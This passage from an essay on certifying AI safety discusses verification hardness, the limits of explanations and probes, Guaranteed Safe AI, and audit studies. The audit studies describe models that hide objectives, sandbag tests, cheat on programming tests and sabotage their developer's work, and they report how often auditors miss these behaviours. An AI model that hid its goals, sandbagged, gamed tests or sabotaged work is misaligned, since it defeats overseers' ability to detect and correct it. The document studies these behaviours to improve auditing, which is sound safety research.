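Some hardness results rely on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Froese and colleagues used it to argue that brute force, which checks every region of the input space on which the network is linear, is essentially the best way to verify a ReLU network in general. With $\ell$ layers, $n$ neurons per hidden layer and $d$ inputs, the number of regions can grow like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$.

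In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, also found by AI, and both companies published computer-checked proofs. The claim that brute force is essentially optimal is therefore no longer supported. It could still be true, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out. The NP-completeness result never depended on the hypothesis, and P versus NP is still open.

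The refutation is unlikely to make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

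### Simple explanations must be wrong somewhere

For people to understand an explanation of a large model, it must be much simpler than the model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* proves that any such explanation is wrong on at least one input. It measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation $g$ simpler than the model $f$ matched it on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. Then $f$ would be no more complex than $g$, which is a contradiction. The input on which $g$ is wrong might be the one that triggers the behaviour we want to rule out.

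The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or by how much. *The Limits of AI Explainability* addresses this with a counting argument about random functions that give a yes or no for each string of $n$ bits. The argument shows that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of $2^n$ answers will almost always be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The paper claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but this can't be right, because a table with a few rows missing can be wrong only on those rows. Trained networks are also far from random, so the result may not apply to them.

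Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit. Leaving out some small terms, and measuring everything in bits, they show that on average

$$\text{model's surprise} + \text{length of explanation} \;\ge\; \text{complexity of the right answer}.$$

The model's surprise is low when it gives the right answer a high probability. Anyone who could recover the model's exact probabilities from an explanation could use them to compress the right answers, and no compression can be shorter than their shortest description. For example, if the right answers take 10,000 bits to describe on average and the model's surprise is 6,000 bits, the explanations must average at least about 4,000 bits. Each of these explanations covers the model's behaviour on one prompt, and an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as any of them. Suzuki and Wang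 conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues that no set of readable rules can capture what makes language models valuable. A full explanation in such rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of hand-written program that dominated AI in the 1980s, and expert systems were much weaker than language models. But their weakness shows only that the rules people managed to write were too weak, and stronger rules may still be possible.

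The best reply to all three arguments is that an inexact explanation can still rule a behaviour out. An overapproximation is inexact, but it is sound because it may include behaviours the model lacks and never omits one the model has.

An extremely complex model can also have a very short proof that it lacks a behaviour. Suppose a network stores a million random numbers and returns one of them for each input, but its last step replaces anything above 1 with 1. Any exact description of the network must be about as long as the list of numbers, but proving that the output never exceeds 1 takes one line, because only the last step matters.

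Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only explanations that reproduce the model's probabilities to any desired precision, and they leave less faithful ones to future work. *The Limits of AI Explainability* similarly argues that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error together. But a certificate only needs the error to be smaller than the explanation's distance from the unsafe set.

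This reply shows that a simple explanation can be enough, but not that a useful one exists for every model. Suppose all we know about a function is that its output never changes faster than its input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* describes a way to approximate such a function by dividing the input space into small cubes and using one value for each. Keeping the error below 0.1 when each input is between 0 and 1 takes 64 cubes for two inputs but about a trillion for ten. A language model has far more than ten inputs, so a short explanation would have to use some structure the model has learned.

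### Probes that merge different states

A probe reads some quantity from a model's activations, and it usually gives the same reading for many different internal states. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows that this limits claims of absence. If $\phi(s)$ is the model's internal state on input $s$ and $p$ is the probe, then different readings $p(\phi(s_1))$ and $p(\phi(s_2))$ imply different states, but equal readings don't imply equal states. A probe can therefore prove that a model distinguishes two inputs, but it can prove that the model fails to distinguish them only if the probe loses no information.

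For example, suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and its output is $a_1 + \rho(a_2 - 4)$. A probe that reads only $a_1$ gives 0.3 for both $(0.3, 0)$ and $(0.3, 5)$, but the model outputs 0.3 for the first state and 1.3 for the second. Someone who saw only the probe's readings might conclude that the model treats the two states alike.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Two activations can have identical feature strengths, and therefore identical reconstructions, but different reconstruction errors. The later layers receive the original activations, so they can respond to the difference.

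However, a coarse reading can still support a certificate if we judge every state that shares it by the worst one. Let $H$ be a set that contains every state the domain can produce, and let $F(h)$ be the output that the rest of the model computes from state $h$. If someone proves that

$$\max_{h \in H,\; p(h) = r} F(h) \le B$$

for a reading $r$, then the output can't exceed $B$ whenever the probe reads $r$. In the example, suppose someone proves that $a_2$ never exceeds 4.1 on the domain. A reading of 0.3 then guarantees an output of at most 0.4. It also guarantees that any two inputs with this reading have outputs within 0.1 of each other. This is weaker than proving that the model treats them identically, but it is often enough.

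Verifiers often merge states like this, as the rule of signs does when it treats all negative numbers alike. With real probes, the worst of the merged states may be very bad. A probe that reads one number from GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations leaves 767 dimensions free, so the guarantee is useless unless someone bounds how much those dimensions can affect the model's output. For a sparse autoencoder, a proof that the reconstruction error is at most $\delta$ would help, because any two activations with the same feature strengths would then be within $2\delta$ of each other. But Ladner and Althoff's bounds of this kind cover only small boxes of activations.

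### Behaviours without a formula

A certificate needs a definition of the unsafe set that a computer can apply, and people haven't agreed on one for deception, manipulation or harm. So it seems that nobody can certify that a model lacks these behaviours, even if they understand the model completely.

Testing is less affected by this problem. A person can read a transcript and judge whether the model deceived someone, even without a general definition of deception. But a certificate has to cover outputs that nobody has read, so it needs a definition that settles every case in advance.

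Deception is especially hard to define because it depends on much more than the text. Roughly, it means deliberately causing someone to believe something false, so whether a sentence is deceptive depends on the facts, what the listener already believes, and what the speaker is trying to do.

One response is to certify something narrower. A bank might want proof that its chatbot never reveals another customer's account number, or a company that its coding agent never issues a command to delete files outside its own folder. These guarantees are useful, and their unsafe sets are fairly easy to define. But a coding agent that never issues such a command could still write a program that deletes the files when somebody else runs it.

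We could also define the behaviour through the model's internal features. For example, the unsafe set could contain every case in which the model asserts something while a feature for "this is false" is active. A verifier could check this definition, at least in principle. But we would have to trust that the feature is active whenever the model represents a statement as false, which is one of the doubtful premises about features discussed earlier. The certificate would not cover any lies the feature misses. Using a second model to judge which outputs are deceptive has the same weakness, because the judge's mistakes would carry over to the certificate.

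People could also make the unsafe set larger than necessary. If it contains every deceptive output, proving that the model never produces anything in it rules out deception, even if it also contains many honest outputs. For example, a help desk could limit its chatbot to 200 replies that staff have checked and treat everything else as unsafe. This avoids having to define deception but makes the chatbot much less useful. Staff would also have to be sure that none of the 200 replies could mislead anyone in any conversation, and they would be relying on their own judgement for that, not a proof.

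### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a more ambitious solution. Developers would write a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects on the world, and a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The specification should reflect the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The paper acknowledges that harm and causation are hard to formalise, but cites existing theories of both and suggests using several specifications at once when no single one is adequate.

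This approach lets the unsafe set include effects on people, not just strings of text. But if the world model leaves out a way in which advice can hurt someone, the verifier can approve a system that causes that harm. Under the proposal, the world model should therefore cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, overapproximate what could happen, so that its errors are also on the safe side.

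Critics doubt that anyone can build such a world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, credits Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds with the two most substantive critiques. In the comments on the post, a critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, or that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. In another comment, someone asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it.

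Dickson objects that advocates expect proofs to guarantee 0% failure rates for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the proposal, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. The correction is fair, but the question about psychology remains, because someone who wants to prove that the probability of manipulation is below one in a million still has to define manipulation and model how people respond to it.

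The approach looks most promising where engineers can describe a system's surroundings with equations, as they can for aircraft controllers. The world model for a chatbot would have to include the millions of people it talks to. An overapproximation that allowed for every way they might react would probably include harm from almost any reply, so the verifier could approve almost nothing.

### Exact explanations

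A model's weights and the code that runs them explain its behaviour exactly, though not in a way people can understand. They are no simpler than the model and merge none of its states, so the simplicity theorem and Mahran's result don't apply to them. Those results limit only explanations that leave something out, and a tight enough proven bound on the omitted part overcomes both limits.

The other two arguments apply even to the weights. Deciding whether the weights allow a behaviour is the NP-complete problem itself, and it requires a definition of the behaviour. The computation may be manageable for the networks people actually train, but even a complete understanding of a network wouldn't settle what people mean by deception.

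## What it is worth to look inside a model and find nothing

Nobody can yet certify that a large language model lacks a behaviour, so developers have to rely on weaker evidence. Researchers look for the behaviour, sometimes by examining the model's internals, and report that they didn't find it. We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much not finding the behaviour should reassure us.

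### Updating on a clean result

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has the behaviour. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the chance that the search finds the behaviour if it is there, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the behaviour after a search finds nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 10% and there are no false alarms. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the behaviour. A search with a detection rate of 80% catches 80 of them and clears the other 920, of which 20 (about 2.2%) have the behaviour. A search with a detection rate of 30% clears 970, of which 70 (about 7.2%) have the behaviour, which is not far below the original 10%.

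False alarms also make a clean result less informative. If the search that detects 80% of models with the behaviour also wrongly flags half the models without it, a clean result leaves a 4.3% chance that the model has the behaviour, instead of 2.2%. If the search flags models with and without the behaviour equally often, a clean result is no evidence that the behaviour is absent.

For a search that finds nothing to lower the probability that a model has the behaviour from 10% to 0.1%, its detection rate would have to be about 99.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that high, researchers would need about 330 independent test cases without a miss.

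### Audits where someone knows the answer

To measure detection rates, researchers train a model to have a behaviour and ask other people, or AI agents, to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this with a model that had a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. That is a good result, but it comes from four attempts on one model.

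AI agents can repeat the same audit many times. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to finding the objective. Another agent, which only held conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

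Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model with different tools, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives the probability that a model has a behaviour after a clean result, for each detection rate, assuming a 10% prior and no false alarms.

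| Search | Detection rate | Left of a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, one agent | 13% | 8.8% |
| Hidden objective, many agents pooled | 42% | 6.1% |
| Ten planted behaviours, conversations only | 70% | 3.2% |
| AuditBench, ordinary chat | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| AuditBench, internal tools on the easiest models | 46.9% | 5.6% |
| AuditBench, average tool on the hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

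The best tool in AuditBench uses a second language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, without looking inside the audited model. Internal tools helped on the easiest models, where ordinary chat found the hidden behaviour 40.2% of the time, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models trained more strongly against confessing.

These rates are only a rough guide to the value of a clean result. The agent always had to make ten guesses, so it never reported finding nothing. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Even a perfect score on 56 models would only show, with 95% confidence, that the search misses fewer than about 5% of cases like these. The true uncertainty would be larger, because the 56 models share 14 behaviours.

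A search can also miss a behaviour even when the tool has found relevant evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and didn't work out what the model was doing. For a different behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the success rate on one model from 1 run in 16 to 8, while two of the tools that generate varied prompts reached 15.

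*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also tested for false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team made two models that sandbagged and three that didn't, and gave the harmless models odd habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one sandbagger, and the only model they cleared was the other sandbagger.

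Probes for deception did better than reading transcripts. They correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but they also flagged harmless models for habits such as using double negatives. When the auditors could also train the models, training on a single correct example of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance. Some harmless models improved too, so the auditors still classified only two of five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this training to remove any sandbagging, which they can do without knowing whether it is there. They say that their ten models, counting a practice round, are too few to support any quantitative guarantee.

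### Looking inside compared with asking

A tool that looks inside a model may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 720 small models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation.

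An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues asked a model for its reasons by starting its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

| Extra information | True explanations | False explanations | No explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
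| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.3% |

Asking the models worked best when their explanations were truthful. When they were not, the best method was relevance patching, which uses gradients to measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact. It improved accuracy by about four or five points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

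Gradient methods were fairly good at separating the facts a model used from those it ignored, while scores from sparse autoencoders did no better than chance. A low autoencoder score for a fact was therefore no evidence that the model ignored it. This result may not apply to every use of autoencoders, since each score depended on whether a feature's label mentioned the fact.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

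The detection rates measured so far come from behaviours that researchers planted, usually with a little extra training. The behaviours people worry about would arise during a model's main training, and nobody knows the detection rate for those.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show in *The Model Organism Lottery* how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They used different training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tried to make each quirk about equally strong across methods. They searched for the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

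The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into one of the model's original training stages, which is more realistic, the rate was 10.8%. If the prior probability of the quirk is 10%, finding nothing would lower it to 6.1% in the first case and 9.0% in the second. The oracles also compared each model with a version from before the quirk was added, and an auditor looking for a natural behaviour may not have such a version.

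Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, suggest why planted behaviours can be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow training often makes the planted topic show up in the activations even when nothing in the prompt calls for it. For example, an auditor can find a secret word by looking for concepts that are active but absent from the conversation. Natural behaviours are usually a response to something in the prompt, so the active concepts fit the conversation.

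The researchers tested this on behaviours found in real conversations. In one, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. An agent had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words had all helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but none improved the agent's predictions here.

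This experiment tests whether tools can explain a behaviour that someone has already seen, not whether they can find a hidden one. It doesn't measure how often tools detect hidden behaviours, but it is a good reason not to assume that success on planted behaviours will carry over to behaviours that weren't planted.

Pando may also err in the other direction, by underrating the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's other abilities, and that the damage can make the behaviour harder to find. Across 19 of the models with quirks, the logit lens revealed more in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, and the Pando models had also lost some ability. In medical models with planted biases, however, less damaged models revealed more about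 a racial bias but less about a gender bias.

Some behaviours may leave no sign on the inputs that researchers examine. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training examples fitted two rules, one that only counts brackets and one that also checks their order. The rule a model would apply to new strings could usually be predicted from its attention patterns on familiar ones. But a few models judged new strings by their first bracket alone, which they didn't do on familiar strings. Li and colleagues think this came from a leftover circuit that the models had learned to suppress only on familiar inputs.

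### One layer of evidence or a full account

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that interpretability probably isn't a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though he used to think it was. Current tools make errors, and proving that a model has no circuit for deception seems incredibly hard. "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" he asks, and he doubts that anyone can say whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. He also expects testing from the outside to fall short of high reliability. He is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

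Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the behaviour. If ordinary chat, with AuditBench's detection rate of 35.5%, finds nothing, the chance falls to 6.7%. If an internal search with a detection rate of 30% also finds nothing, the chance falls to 4.8%, provided the two searches miss cases independently. If the internal search misses everything that chat misses, the chance stays at 6.7%.

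Searching a model's internals may become more useful relative to questioning the model. A commenter on Nanda's post points out that companies put far more effort into making a chatbot's answers sound friendly than researchers do with their test models. Asking a commercial model about its goals may therefore work less well than the experiments suggest, while a search of its internals might still find them.

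Amodei hopes to block all jailbreaks, which would take more than another imperfect search. Some people hope to understand models almost completely. In another comment on Nanda's post, someone suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Replacing a network with a program removes an unknown trigger in much the same way.

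The idea is sound in principle, but by one reply's estimate, explanations so far account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. According to another, features that don't quite mean what researchers think could carry unwanted behaviour into the part they keep. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 his team had moved away from complete understanding towards work it could test on current models.

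### How developers word their findings

Developers already use these tools on models they release. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability in its system cards (safety test reports) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to address questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model realised it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic mostly hedged about how far to trust the answers.

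Anthropic's risk report on sabotage cites audits before release as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company. Anthropic has tested whether such an audit would catch a saboteur. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. The audit looked at the models' behaviour, not their internals. A researcher working with an AI agent classified all five models correctly, but the agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

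Treutlein and colleagues tentatively conclude (their word is "suggests") that their audit "would detect if current Claude models were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic". This covers only overt sabotage, because they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The audit caught all three saboteurs, but at 95% confidence that result is consistent with a detection rate as low as 37%. The human auditor was more cautious about the two harmless models. Both had shown some worrying behaviour but no clear pattern of sabotage, and the auditor would say only that each had a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur.
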